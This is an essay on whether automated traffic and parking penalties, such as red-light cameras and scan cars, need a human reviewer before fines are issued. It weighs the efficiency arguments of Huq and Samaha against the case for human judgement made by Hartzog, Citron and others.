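# Automated penalties without human review: when efficiency justifies removing the reviewer from low-stakes, rule-bound enforcement

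## How penalties are automated and where a person can check them

Automated enforcement uses sensors and computers to find breaches of a rule and penalise the people responsible. The most familiar form is the traffic camera. A camera at a junction photographs a car that crosses on red, a person or program matches the number plate to an owner, and a fine arrives by post. Many cities also run scan cars, which use cameras to read the plates of parked cars and check them against a register of parking rights. Tax offices use computers to compare the date a return arrived with its due date.

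The United States has used traffic cameras for decades. According to *Automated Enforcement in a New Era* (2023), a report by the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the states' highway safety offices, 24 states and the District of Columbia permitted red-light cameras in November 2023, and 24 states and the District permitted speed cameras. The number of communities with speed cameras rose from 137 in 2018 to 183 in 2022, while the number with red-light cameras fell from 403 to 337. A third common type, mounted on school buses, photographs drivers who pass while children are getting on or off.

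### One red-light case, from sensor to fine

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a law review article that argues for keeping some human inefficiency in the process, divides enforcement into three stages. Surveillance detects possible breaches, whether through an officer watching the road or an unattended sensor. Analysis identifies the person and decides whether they are guilty and what the penalty should be. Action carries out the penalty, which for a traffic offence usually means delivering a ticket.

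An agency can automate one stage of enforcement and leave the others to people. A police radar gun automates only the speed measurement, which is one part of surveillance, and the officer does the rest by hand. At the other extreme, Hartzog and colleagues describe a red-light system in which a camera photographs the car, a computer looks up the owner's address, and a machine prints and mails the ticket.

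Seattle's scheme lies between these. The city started with six cameras at four junctions in 2006, issued 16,539 citations in the first twelve months, and had 31 cameras at 23 junctions by September 2013. Readers can follow one case through the scheme in the city's public guide, *Automated Photo Enforcement Program*.

A sensing device tracks each car approaching a red light and triggers the cameras if it predicts that the car will not stop. Designs vary from place to place. *Red light cameras*, a guide from the government of Victoria, Australia, describes wire loops in the road whose electromagnetic field registers the metal of a passing vehicle, sensors that respond to the energy of its tyres, and radar. Many systems allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes.

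Seattle's camera takes two still photographs. The first shows the car behind the stop line with the signal already red, which rules out a driver who was already in the junction when the light changed. The second shows the same car fully past the line with the signal still red. A video clip shows the surrounding traffic. All the images show the car from behind because Washington State law forbids pictures of the people inside.

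The images then go to the data centre of the city's contractor, American Traffic Solutions, which screens them against criteria set by the police department and discards events that are plainly not violations. There are always some of these, because weather and other uncontrollable factors can trigger a camera falsely. Trained police officers review the remaining cases and either reject them or authorise a citation. Nobody has to identify the driver, because the law presumes that it was the registered owner.

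Washington State Legislature's *RCW 46.63.220 Automated traffic safety cameras* requires the city to mail the owner a notice within 14 days of the violation. The notice must include a certificate that states the facts and is based on an inspection of the images. The certificate is prima facie evidence, meaning that a court accepts it unless the owner produces something to rebut it. The statute caps the fine at $145, or double that for speeding in a school zone, and keeps the infraction off the owner's driving record.

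The owner can pay the fine or ask for one of two hearings. At a contested hearing, the city has to prove that the violation more likely than not occurred. At a mitigation hearing, the owner admits the violation and explains the circumstances, and the court may reduce or waive the fine. Owners whose car had been stolen, or who had already sold it, can also submit a sworn declaration.

The three-stage model of Hartzog and colleagues counts the trial as part of analysis, so guilt is settled before the penalty takes effect. Camera fines depart from this order because the demand for payment comes first, and a hearing follows only if the owner asks for one.

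### Where a person can stand

Most camera schemes still have a reviewer, a person who examines each flagged case before the penalty is issued. In Seattle, police officers do this on a screen. In Florida, City of Tampa police watch a twelve-second video of every potential violation, half of it from before the car ran the light, and check that the plate matches the vehicle. The Washington State Legislature also allows reviews by trained civilian employees of police agencies and by public works or transport staff who work under a traffic engineer. MRSC's *Automated Traffic Safety Cameras*, a guide for Washington's local governments, adds that these civilians need training and certification first. In New York, according to City of New York's *Red light camera violations*, transport department staff confirm that the car with the recorded plate ran the light and certify that the camera was working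 properly that day.

A reviewer can instead go to the scene. This works for parked cars, which are often still there, but not for a car that ran a red light and drove off. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026) that some municipalities send a warden to a car that a scan car has flagged, while others have staff decide from the pictures alone. A warden at the scene can see that the driver is unloading boxes, which a photograph taken in passing may miss.

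An official can also check a penalty after it is issued, if the penalised person appeals. An appeal here means any challenge that person brings at this stage, whether to the agency or to a court, so both of Seattle's hearings count. The official who hears an appeal has the driver's own account, which no earlier reviewer had, but sees only the cases that people bring.

Finally, a person can check the system as a whole. In Victoria, independent officers regularly test whether fixed cameras detect offences correctly. Washington's statute requires cities to publish the number of crashes and notices issued for each camera location. It also requires an audit of the equipment supplier every three years if the contract has no quality controls for the images, and it forbids paying the supplier a share of the fines. An inspector who checks the system may never look at an individual case. Testing the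 equipment can expose a faulty sensor that would have produced thousands of wrong fines, but it will not reveal that a particular driver crossed on red to let an ambulance through.

From here on, "full automation" means that a system detects a violation, decides the penalty and issues it without a person first examining the individual case, whether at a screen or on the street. A fully automated scheme can still have appeals, and inspectors can still test its cameras.

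In everyday use, "automated" has a looser meaning than this. GHSA calls a system "totally automated" if it captures a plate and sends a citation to the registered owner, a definition that doesn't specify whether anyone checks the picture first. Seattle also calls its programme automated, although an officer must approve each fine before it is sent. Some jurisdictions outside the United States have also automated the issuing of fines. Two schemes with the same cameras and fines can therefore differ in whether a person reviews a penalty before it is issued.

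### Rote rules, low stakes and discretion

Whether a reviewer has anything useful to do depends partly on the rule. A rote rule is one that an official or a computer can apply by checking a few recorded facts, without judging purpose, excuse or degree. A speed limit is a clear example, because applying it requires only the measured speed, the place and the limit in force there. A rule against careless driving is at most partly rote. A camera could record how close one car came to the next, or how far it drifted out of its lane, but those measurements alone can't establish carelessness, which also depends on the traffic, the weather and what a careful driver would have done.

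The stakes of a penalty are low if a wrongful one does the person little harm and the authority can fully reverse it. An ordinary parking fine meets both conditions. The Dutch interior minister, Heerma (2026), told parliament in *onterechte parkeerboetes door scanauto's* that when a parking fine turns out to be wrong, the authority or a court annuls it and the driver gets back any money already paid. A driving licence suspension is harder to classify. It may last only a few weeks, and the authority can restore the licence, but the driver cannot get back the shifts missed in the meantime.

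The size of a fine is not always a good measure of the stakes, which also depend on what happens to people who do not pay. The Fines and Fees Justice Center, an American campaign group, warns in *Fine-Based Automatic Traffic Enforcement (ATE)* that people who cannot pay camera fines quickly enough may face added fees, the loss of their licence, a warrant or jail.

Discretion is the lawful freedom to waive, reduce or not pursue a penalty even though a breach occurred. A traffic officer has it at the roadside. Hartzog and colleagues describe an officer who stops only drivers above the officer's own threshold, which may differ from the legal limit. The Seattle court has discretion at a mitigation hearing, where the violation is no longer in dispute.

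An official who cancels a fine is sometimes applying the law correctly rather than exercising discretion. An owner is not liable for an offence committed while a thief had the car, and a driver who sped to get a badly injured passenger to hospital may have a legal defence of necessity.

Leniency written into a rule in advance is a harder case. Washington's statute gives recipients of public assistance a 50 per cent reduction on a first camera fine, and on any others issued within 21 days of it, if they ask. The authority must grant the reduction, so no official weighs the person's circumstances, and a computer with access to the benefit records could apply it. The grace period at a red light is similar, since it is built into the camera's timing. Both soften the rule for a whole class of cases, but neither lets anyone respond to a case that the drafters did not foresee.

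### Written rules and image recognition

The word "automated" also covers two different kinds of technology. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to a US federal agency that studies administrative procedure, points out that "algorithmic tools" can include even a handheld calculator. Much of the older enforcement equipment is nearly that simple. A programmer writes out the full rule, such as a fine for driving above a certain speed, and the software compares each measurement with that limit. Anyone who can open the program can read the rule and see why a case was decided as it was. If the fine is wrong, the measurement was bad, a register was out of date or the programmer wrote the rule incorrectly.

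Karanicolas defines machine learning as algorithms that can improve themselves using training data. To build a camera that detects phone use, developers train a model on many photographs until it can distinguish drivers who are holding a phone from those who are not. The model learns what a phone in a hand looks like from patterns in the images, not from a written description, and it may also flag a driver holding a dark wallet at the same angle.

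The company Acusensus sells a camera system that detects phone use and missing seat belts. Nott's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* reports that, according to the company, likely offences go to a person for anonymised review. In 2023 GHSA described a trial of such cameras in North Carolina, limited to commercial vehicles, and wider use in Australia. Automated recognition can get apparently simple facts wrong. Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions* (2026) reports that a transit agency in Alameda, California, sent $110 tickets to the owners of some cars legally parked away from a bus stop, although the agency said its staff reviewed the cases.

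A single machine often combines recognition with written rules. A scan car uses image recognition to read a number plate, and ordinary software then looks the plate up in a register of parking rights. If the camera misreads a character, a mismatch between the car in the picture and the make and colour on record for that plate can expose the error. When a camera detects a driver holding a phone, there is no register to check, because the model infers the offence itself. A ban on holding a phone at the wheel can therefore be a rote rule even though the evidence for a breach has to be interpreted.

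### The question and three answers

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) wants officials to give human reasons for their decisions, but accepts automated application of the law in "low-stakes and simple scenarios" if people can appeal to a person within a reasonable time and distance. One example is a video of a car passing a red light. Pasquale thinks such scenarios are relatively rare.

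People disagree about when a public body may issue a small penalty without a reviewer under a rule that can be applied mechanically, and about which moral and legal concerns the savings can outweigh. They also disagree about how rare exceptional cases are and what an agency owes the people it fines in them. Some would remove the reviewer wherever the rule really is mechanical and the stakes are low, because the money and time saved are worth more than the few errors a reviewer would catch. Others want a person to exercise judgement in every case before the state punishes anyone, however small the penalty, because no rule foresees all the circumstances in which people break it. A third view is that people do more good hearing appeals and auditing the system than approving one flagged case after another.

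## The case for removing the reviewer

People who would remove the reviewer argue that an officer who spends an hour approving red-light videos loses that hour for other work, and achieves very little if nearly every video shows what the camera reported. Their argument has four premises: the rule is settled, the facts are on record, a reviewer adds little to them, and the time saved does more good elsewhere. If all four hold for a small fine, a city that keeps the reviewer is wasting money and may even be making its decisions worse.

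American law professors have made the fullest versions of the argument, writing about more serious decisions such as bail and disability benefits. This helps the case for automated fines, because anyone who would let a computer decide who stays in jail before trial should also accept an automated €60 parking fine. But much of the professors' evidence concerns predictions of what people will do, whereas a fine punishes something that has already happened.

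### The four premises

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, supports the first premise by contrasting a speed limit with a command to drive reasonably. A driver accused of breaking the command can cite the empty road, the dry weather or anything else that bears on what was reasonable. A legislature that sets a numerical limit excludes these considerations. Huq concludes that a later human reviewer will rarely add anything of value, since no new reason could change the result.

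A driver who broke the speed limit may still have a defence of necessity, but such cases do little to justify keeping a reviewer. The reviewing officer sees the same pictures the machine used, and they rarely show an emergency. The driver usually has to report the emergency after the notice arrives.

The US Supreme Court accepted a mechanical rule for much larger sums in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), as *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) recounts. The Social Security Administration faced criticism for backlogs and inconsistent disability decisions, so it gave its judges a grid. A judge took evidence on the claimant's disability and past work, then used the grid to determine whether the agency owed benefits. The Court upheld the grid, provided that claimants could present their own facts before the judge applied it. Camera schemes reverse that order, so the case supports mechanical rules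 more strongly than it supports fining people before hearing from them.

The second premise, that the facts are on record, is stronger for cameras than for most of the tools Huq discusses. Suppose nine in ten drivers on a road break the speed limit. A city that fined every car on the road would be right 90 per cent of the time, but nobody would accept the policy. A camera's reading is a different kind of evidence because it would normally have been lower if that particular driver had gone more slowly. Huq takes this distinction from the philosopher Martin Smith and others, and connects it to deterrence, since a fine gives drivers no reason to slow down if they will get it at any speed.

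The presumption that the registered owner was driving does not meet this standard, because it identifies the same person no matter who drove. Seattle's reviewers cannot correct this, because their photos never show the driver.

On the third premise, Huq argues that a reviewer can even make decisions less accurate, because the person may overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate overall. Predicting whether someone will reoffend is much harder than reading a number plate, so a city cannot infer from these studies how its own reviewers perform. But the studies do show that a city should not assume a human check is an improvement.

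The law professor Adam Samaha approaches the same premise through rubber-stamping, in which someone with formal authority approves another's decision without seriously reconsidering it. In the abstract of *Rubber Stamps* (2025), reprinted in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, he calls the case against the practice "surprisingly limited". Officials often have far more to sign than they can read, and a quick signature may produce acceptable decisions at a tolerable cost.

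Daniel Walters, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2026, explains the trade-off between the resources a decision process uses and the quality of the decisions it produces. A rote stamp adds a step but barely improves the decision, so it is usually worse than handing the decision outright to whoever really makes it. Samaha would still tolerate many stamps, especially on low-priority decisions. But when an officer approves a camera fine in two seconds, the same reasoning leads naturally to full automation, because the camera already determines the outcome and the city is paying an officer just to sign off on it.

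The city could try to make the reviewer's signature a real check. Samaha finds that the methods most likely to work, such as auditing whether officials thought about a decision or making them explain it live, are also the most expensive. Personal sign-offs and waiting periods are cheap but achieve little. Software that drafts reasons makes rubber-stamping easier to hide. A city with inattentive reviewers can therefore pay much more per case for real review, stop paying for review, or keep paying for a formality, and the last option is hard to defend on any view.

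The fourth premise is that the money spent on review could be put to other uses. Huq relies on a passage by the American judge Henry Friendly, who wrote that every safeguard uses limited resources and that at some point another safeguard costs far more than it is worth to the people it protects. Huq calls safeguards beyond that point "undue process", a phrase from an earlier article by Samaha. Engstrom similarly worries that new procedures, however well meant, can further slow governments that are already slow and afraid of risk, and that wealthy, well-organised people tend to use these procedures most.

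Huq would spend the money on audits. Suppose a register of parking permits omits every resident of a new housing block. A reviewer may notice some of the wrong fines and cancel them one at a time, but the register stays wrong. An auditor who finds the pattern can correct the register for everybody. Huq thinks case-by-case review may even delay such repairs, because it patches a system that needs fixing. Engstrom writes that automated tools may be biased at scale but are also "perfectible at scale".

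A city that dismisses its reviewers may spend the savings on auditors, or it may spend them on resurfacing a road, in which case the residents of the housing block will keep getting fines. The premise holds only if the authority does the testing.

Huq's argument also counts against appeals, which most defenders of automated fines want to keep. Huq rejects a right to human judgement after a machine has classified someone, and that right covers an appeal as well as a reviewer at a screen. Huq doubts that the people who appeal are mainly those with good grounds, and expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals. So a city cannot use all of Huq's reasoning to remove the reviewer and then rely on appeals to correct mistakes. It would do better to disagree with Huq about appeals, because the driver knows things that neither a reviewer nor an auditor can find in the pictures.

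### Consistency, speed and bias

Defenders add that computers treat like cases alike. Engstrom reports that some Social Security judges granted disability benefits in 10 per cent of their cases and others in 90 per cent. Huq points to federal sentencing, where the Supreme Court freed judges from binding guidelines in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places.

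Both examples involve hard questions on which people are likely to differ. A reviewer who only has to check whether a car was behind the line when the light was red has much less room to be inconsistent. The argument from consistency is therefore weakest for the rote rules that best suit full automation.

Drivers benefit from hearing about fines quickly. A driver who is told within two days can still remember where the car was and find the parking receipt. Someone who parks every morning in a bay that is no longer free will also collect fewer fines before learning of the mistake. Review can delay notice by days if cases wait in a queue, though a city can shorten the queue without removing the reviewer.

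The argument from bias is the most serious of the three. *Discretionless Policing* (Joh, 2007) starts from the fact that American police cannot enforce every traffic law, so they must choose whom to stop. The vehicle code is detailed enough to give an officer a reason to stop almost anyone. Police stop Black and Latino drivers out of proportion to their numbers, and often use a traffic offence as a pretext to look for drugs or guns. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that such a stop is lawful if the traffic offence alone would justify it, whatever the officer's real motive.

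Joh proposed putting a transponder in every car to report its speed to units in the road, which would pass the data to a processing station. A first violation might bring only a warning inside the car, and a second a ticket by post. The police would then give up most traffic stops of that kind. Joh judged that a machine could handle six of the seven reasons officers most often gave for stopping a driver, including speeding, red lights, vehicle defects and drunk driving. Joh was unsure only about seat belts, and cameras can now detect a missing belt. The possible effect was large, since police stopped nine million drivers for speeding alone in 2002.

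Traffic cameras allow drivers to be fined by post without a roadside stop that could lead to a search. *Speeding into the Future*, a post on a Berkeley criminal law journal's website, cites a study in which Black drivers were 115 per cent more likely than white drivers to be searched during a traffic stop. Cameras do not remove every source of bias, because somebody still decides where to put them. The Appeal's *Key Challenges for Automated Traffic Enforcement* cites research from Washington, DC, in which communities of colour bore the brunt of the fines.

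But that gain comes from replacing the officer on the road, so a city gets it whether or not someone checks the photograph before the fine goes out. Joh's own plan allowed the police to keep processing and overseeing the tickets. Seattle's reviewers see the back of a car and no faces, so prejudice has little chance to affect their decisions. Joh's argument supports installing cameras but gives little reason to dismiss the people who review the photographs. Joh has also become more cautious about automation, and *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (Joh, 2019) asks whether more of it is worth a loss in the social side of police work.

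### A break-even test

Whether a reviewer is worth paying for depends on how much harm the review prevents. Suppose a share p of a machine's flags are wrong, the reviewer catches a share c of these, and each one caught spares somebody a harm L. Reviewing one case then prevents harm worth p·c·L on average.

Against this stands the cost of the review itself, r. The reviewer may also drop a share w of the correct cases, which make up 1 − p of the total, and each one dropped loses the value of a correct penalty, G. Review pays if

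p·c·L > r + (1 − p)·w·G

L includes the time and worry that a wrongful fine causes as well as the money, and it falls if most of the people affected quickly get refunds on appeal. G is the good the penalty does by keeping junctions safe or parking bays free. It excludes the fine itself, because the driver loses whatever the city gains.

In an invented example, the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of flagged cases, a wrongful fine does €100 of harm, a review costs €0.50, and the reviewer never dismisses a correctly flagged case. A reviewer who catches half of the errors prevents €1.00 of harm per case, which is more than the review costs, but one who catches a tenth prevents only €0.20. The review breaks even when the reviewer catches 25 per cent of the errors. The table shows these two results and what happens when other figures change.

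| Invented case | Harm prevented per case | Cost per case | Does review pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer catches 50% of errors | €1.00 | €0.50 | Yes |
| Reviewer catches 10% of errors | €0.20 | €0.50 | No |
| Reviewer catches 50%, but drops 2% of correct cases worth €40 each | €1.00 | €1.28 | No |
| Reviewer catches every error, but the machine is wrong in only 0.4% of cases | €0.40 | €0.50 | No |
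| Reviewer catches 10%, and a wrongful fine does €1,000 of harm | €2.00 | €0.50 | Yes |

The third row illustrates Huq's worry that a fairly good reviewer can still do more harm than good by letting offenders off. The fourth is the best case for defenders of removing the reviewer, because the machine is so accurate that even a perfect reviewer costs more than its mistakes. The last shows why they have to limit the argument to low stakes. If late fees and a suspended licence turn a €100 problem into a €1,000 one, even a careless reviewer saves more than they cost.

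An average error rate can also mislead. If the system can flag doubtful plate readings, and a fifth of those are wrong, a reviewer who catches only a tenth of the errors prevents €2.00 of harm per doubtful case. So the test may justify human review of the blurred photographs but not the rest. Huq is sceptical even of sending only borderline cases to a human, because people will still introduce errors of their own, but that seems too pessimistic for blurred number plates.

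American constitutional law uses a very similar calculation. Due process guarantees that government will not take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide what procedure is fair. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough.

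Under *Mathews*, a court weighs three factors. The private interest at stake corresponds roughly to L. The risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of an extra safeguard correspond to p and c. The government's interest, including the money and work the safeguard would require, includes r. This test helps explain why the Court had reached a different result in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), where it required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare payments that people needed to live on. For a small, refundable fine, the *Mathews* factors tend to support checking later.

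Unlike the break-even test, *Mathews* does not require judges to multiply anything or put a price on a wrong decision. Its three factors also do not separately mention the correct penalties that a reviewer may throw out, which Huq's "undue process" argument brings in. *Mathews* sets a constitutional minimum, so a city that meets it may still have good reason to offer more procedure. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Huq quotes, complained soon after the decision that the Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure, a criticism that also applies to the break-even test.

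### What efficiency can outweigh

Defenders know that people also value procedure because it offers an explanation specific to their case, a personal hearing, mercy for trivial breaches, and the respect that human attention shows. They hold that the savings can outweigh the loss of these things when the fines are small and the rules can be applied mechanically.

Supporters of removing the reviewer think individual reasons are the easiest thing to give up, because a speeding notice already states the time, the place, the measured speed and the limit, and there is hardly anything else to explain. Huq adds that people do supply reasons for a machine's decisions, but earlier, when they design and test it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, compares such systems with a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a food company for storing food too warm has to show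 that the thermometer is accurate, but not how it works. The comparison suits a speed camera well but is weaker for a model that recognises phones, because a driver can dispute what a photograph of a hand shows but not whatever pattern in it the model responded to.

Huq denies that people have a right to a hearing merely for the sake of being heard. The wish to deal with a human being may be a habit that the next generation will not share, and Huq suggests that it may be little more than an aesthetic preference. But research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links the chance to be heard by an official with greater obedience to the law afterwards, though Huq notes that later work has challenged the evidence. Removing the reviewer takes away a check, but it does not deprive the driver of a hearing, because the reviewer works at a screen without the driver present, usually before the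 driver knows about the fine.

The loss of mercy is harder to dismiss. Huq answers that nobody, by definition, has a right to mercy. That is true, but a city can still become harsher by abolishing it. A better answer is that mercy was given unevenly. Joh recalls a study by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick of officers who enforced parking meters. A driver who got back to the car before the officer began writing could ask to be let off. Once the officer had started, leniency was more difficult, because the department had to account for every numbered ticket. Leniency therefore went to drivers who returned in time and asked nicely, whereas a grace period written into the rule at least treats everyone alike.

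Huq argues that a human decision can be less respectful than a machine's. Being judged hurriedly by a powerful stranger can be humiliating, and the stranger may simply dislike you. A machine does not judge anyone in that sense. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese agrees and notes that people often choose services with no human in them. eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool, and customers who have used it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Coglianese expects that people may one day claim a right to a machine's decision where the machine decides better.

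Coglianese and Huq both weigh other values against efficiency. Coglianese worries that an automated state could lack empathy when a decision gravely affects someone's life, and would rather have courts define a right to human empathy than a right to a human decision. Huq treats errors that follow lines of race or sex as a separate wrong, which a lower overall error rate does not cure. Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, made by a system that uses sound data and meets ordinary industry standards of performance.

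In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about European data protection law, which gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. Adam-Prassl finds that this right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and wants the law to promote human agency in other ways.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject a premise of much of this writing, that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Defenders of automation reply that a legislature has already dealt with those considerations when it writes a rote rule. That is a fair answer for a parking meter, but it weakens as the rule leaves more to judgement.

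### Many small savings against one wrong

The weakest step in the argument is adding together different people's gains and losses. Suppose the city's cameras flag a million cases a year, 20,000 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch a tenth of the errors, as before. The reviewers cost €500,000 and spare 2,000 people a harm of €100 each, or €200,000 in all. By the break-even test, the city should dismiss them and keep the difference of €300,000. If the city has half a million taxpayers, each gains 60 cents.

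A driver whom the city has fined for nothing has a much stronger complaint than any taxpayer who loses 60 cents. Adding up the savings and comparing the total with the harm obscures this difference. The calculation also treats a wrongful fine as equivalent to a pothole that does €100 of damage to a tyre. The driver loses the same amount either way, but when the state issues a fine, it also declares that the driver broke the law.

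A defender can try to account for that by raising L. At €250 the careless reviewer breaks even, and at €300 the city should keep paying for the reviews. The verdict therefore depends on how much worse a wrongful penalty is than an ordinary loss of the same size, which somebody has to judge before applying the formula.

Huq replies that a mistake is not in itself a wrong. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, not on certainty, so everyone already accepts that they will sometimes convict the innocent. Huq's test is whether the system as a whole was flawed. But a criminal court tolerates the errors that remain after people have examined the particular case with some care. Under full automation, nobody examines the particular case, and the care goes into designing and testing the system.

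A better reply is that a sensible driver, choosing in advance, might accept a wrongful but refundable €100 fine once in many years in return for a cheaper and quicker system. Every driver runs that small risk and shares in the savings. People accept a similar bargain with toll roads and electricity meters. The objection to adding up small gains is strongest when one person has to bear something terrible for the convenience of many, and a refundable parking fine is not that kind of harm.

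The bargain fails if the errors keep falling on the same people. Errors often have a lasting cause, such as a plate that the software confuses with another or a disabled driver's permit that never reached the register. The 20,000 wrong fines might then fall on 2,000 people, ten each, who would never have agreed to the bargain. Engstrom raises this objection using the philosopher John Rawls's principle that any distribution of burdens must benefit the worst-off, which a few bad systems among many good ones might violate. Engstrom then turns to whether legislatures are likely to act, without answering the objection.

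## The case for keeping human judgement in each decision

The break-even test measures reviewers by the mistakes they catch. People who want human judgement in every decision think reviewers also matter because they can see when the rule fits a case badly, can decide not to punish, and have to answer for the decision afterwards. On this view, a city loses something when it dismisses its reviewers, even if they never found a misread plate.

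Most writers who hold this view had more serious decisions in mind than parking, such as who receives disability care or who may board a plane. An argument that is decisive in those cases may carry little weight when the penalty is a €50 fine for parking too long, so each argument needs to be tested separately on minor penalties.

### The conservation principle

Hartzog and colleagues offer the version closest to traffic fines. Under their conservation principle, a public body that automates surveillance, analysis or action to make it more efficient should deliberately preserve a roughly proportionate amount of inefficiency and indeterminacy elsewhere in the process. Inefficiency here means the time, staff and money that enforcement uses. An outcome is indeterminate if the recorded facts do not settle it in advance, which in practice means that a person is free to decide either way.

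If a city replaces patrols with cameras, surveillance becomes nearly free, so the city should have people examine the cases the cameras flag. If software also decides guilt, a person should review its decisions, and if software sends out the penalties, a person should hear the appeals. Iowa City drafted a much stricter ordinance, which allowed automatic cameras, plate readers and drones for traffic violations only if an officer or parking attendant at the scene saw the violation and issued the ticket in person.

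One reason to keep human judgement in each decision is that designers have to decide in advance how a system will respond, and they cannot foresee every situation. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that drives at 15 miles an hour on a freeway because a repair crew forgot to take down an electronic sign. A person would realise that the sign no longer applied.

Defenders of human review also want to limit harm. When each case costs almost nothing, an agency is tempted to watch more people and punish more of them. Issuing a penalty automatically also takes no staff time, while the accused person has to put things right in their own time. That complaint fits a €50 fine very well, since a city can issue one in a second and a driver who disputes it may lose an evening.

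Their remaining reason is that legislators wrote most of the laws when enforcement took a lot of work, and probably assumed that officers would let many breaches go. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a typical driver could have collected over 500 tickets on an hour's commute.

The assumption is plausible for parking as well. A council that set a €50 fine when a warden passed twice a day knew that most short overstays would go unpunished. But a reviewer does little to restore that leniency, because drivers escaped mainly when no warden came past. The reviewer would have to dismiss valid cases at random to have the same effect. A council that wants to keep the old balance would do better to lower the fine or lengthen the grace period when it introduces scan cars.

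Hartzog and colleagues give an example of careful review. In Modesto, California, the police officer Steve Silva spent a few hours each day reviewing about 40 cars that a contractor's cameras had flagged, and rejected about a fifth of them. He dismissed a case if the picture was poor, if a large vehicle hid the stop line, or if the car was "just real close", because he gave drivers the benefit of the doubt. Silva was checking the evidence when he rejected a poor picture, but he was closer to showing mercy when he let off a driver who was only just over the line.

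The principle does not require someone like Steve Silva for every parking fine. Hartzog and colleagues allow a public body to preserve human choice through appeals, so a city that issued fines without review could comply if officials heard every appeal. They also say that failures in camera schemes annoy innocent people but are not catastrophic, since the penalties are minor. They worry more that agencies find automated systems hard to change once they have adopted them, and that suppliers will want to sell the same technology for more serious offences.

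The principle also does not specify how much inefficiency to keep. There is no unit for comparing a camera that works all night with an official who works until five, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that their theory needs refining for particular circumstances. Nor is inefficiency worth protecting for its own sake. A backlog that delays every notice by a month is inefficient but helps no driver. Inefficiency is valuable only for what people do with the time, and a city could spend the same hours on appeals.

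They concede that automation saves money. Philadelphia collected $17 million in red-light fines in 2013 using cameras, which need no sick leave or pensions. They also concede that preserving human choice often means preserving police discretion, which has a record of racial stereotyping, and they advise anyone applying the principle to consider that removing discretion sometimes has advantages.

### Equity: rules that do not fit the case

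The claim that no rule can foresee every case goes back at least to Plato. Hartzog and colleagues quote his *Statesman*, in which a visitor from Elea argues that no law can lay down exactly what is best and most just for everyone at once, because people and their actions differ too much and hardly anything in human life stays the same.

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a law has to use general terms, so its words will cover some cases that its author would have made an exception for. A good judge corrects the law in those cases by deciding as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and adds that an equitable person does not insist on strict rights and will take less than the law allows.

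The case for human judgement applies to small fines as much as to large ones. A driver who leaves a car in a bay twenty minutes too long because a passenger has a seizure has broken the rule, but no sensible council would want to collect the €50 fine.

But Aristotle's argument does not settle when the correction should be made. If the driver writes in and an official cancels the fine within a week, the driver has lost half an hour and some peace of mind. A benefit claimant whose rent is due before the hearing may lose their home. Whoever makes the correction also has to know about the seizure, which the photograph will not show. For parking, equity is therefore a good reason to have a warden at the scene or an official who reads drivers' letters, but a weak reason to pay somebody to look at the photograph.

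Plato's visitor is also less hostile to rules than the quotation suggests. He says that nobody could sit beside each citizen for life and tell them what to do, so even a wise ruler has to legislate for people in general. He considers strict obedience to the law the second-best course when no ruler has real knowledge. A parking office is close to that position because it knows nothing about the drivers it fines, at least until they reply.

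Pasquale (2018) makes a modern version of the argument in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, claiming that a just and accountable society depends on the flexibility and subtlety of legal language. A parking tariff contains very little such language, whereas a duty to treat a claimant "reasonably" depends on it entirely.

### Technological due process

Citron, an American law professor, turned such worries into advice for agencies in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She starts from the distinction between rules, which fix an outcome for a given set of facts, and standards, which leave an official to weigh the case. Conventional software applies rules, so an agency that automates has chosen to govern by them, perhaps only because they are cheaper to run. According to one account Citron cites, technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have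 been difficult and expensive to automate.

Citron would automate a decision if consistency matters more than discretion, if human prejudice is a greater danger than excessive trust in computers, and if the result does not depend on the particular situation. An ordinary parking overstay does well on these tests. But Citron also says that agencies should not automate policies under which people may plead extenuating circumstances that software cannot anticipate. Taken strictly, this advice would rule out Seattle's camera fines, because drivers there can plead such circumstances at a mitigation hearing. It makes more sense to apply the advice to each stage separately, so that Seattle could automate the notice but would have to keep a human at the hearing.

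Much of the article is about how programmers change the law when they translate it into code, a less visible problem. Colorado's benefits system held breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that no law authorised. Nobody had debated those limits, and the patients had no easy way to discover them.

Citron calls the remedies technological due process. A system should keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each small step in a decision, so that the agency can tell people the reasons for its decision. Officials who hold hearings should learn that computers make mistakes, and should explain in detail how far they relied on one. Suppliers should publish their source code, with exceptions for matters such as national security.

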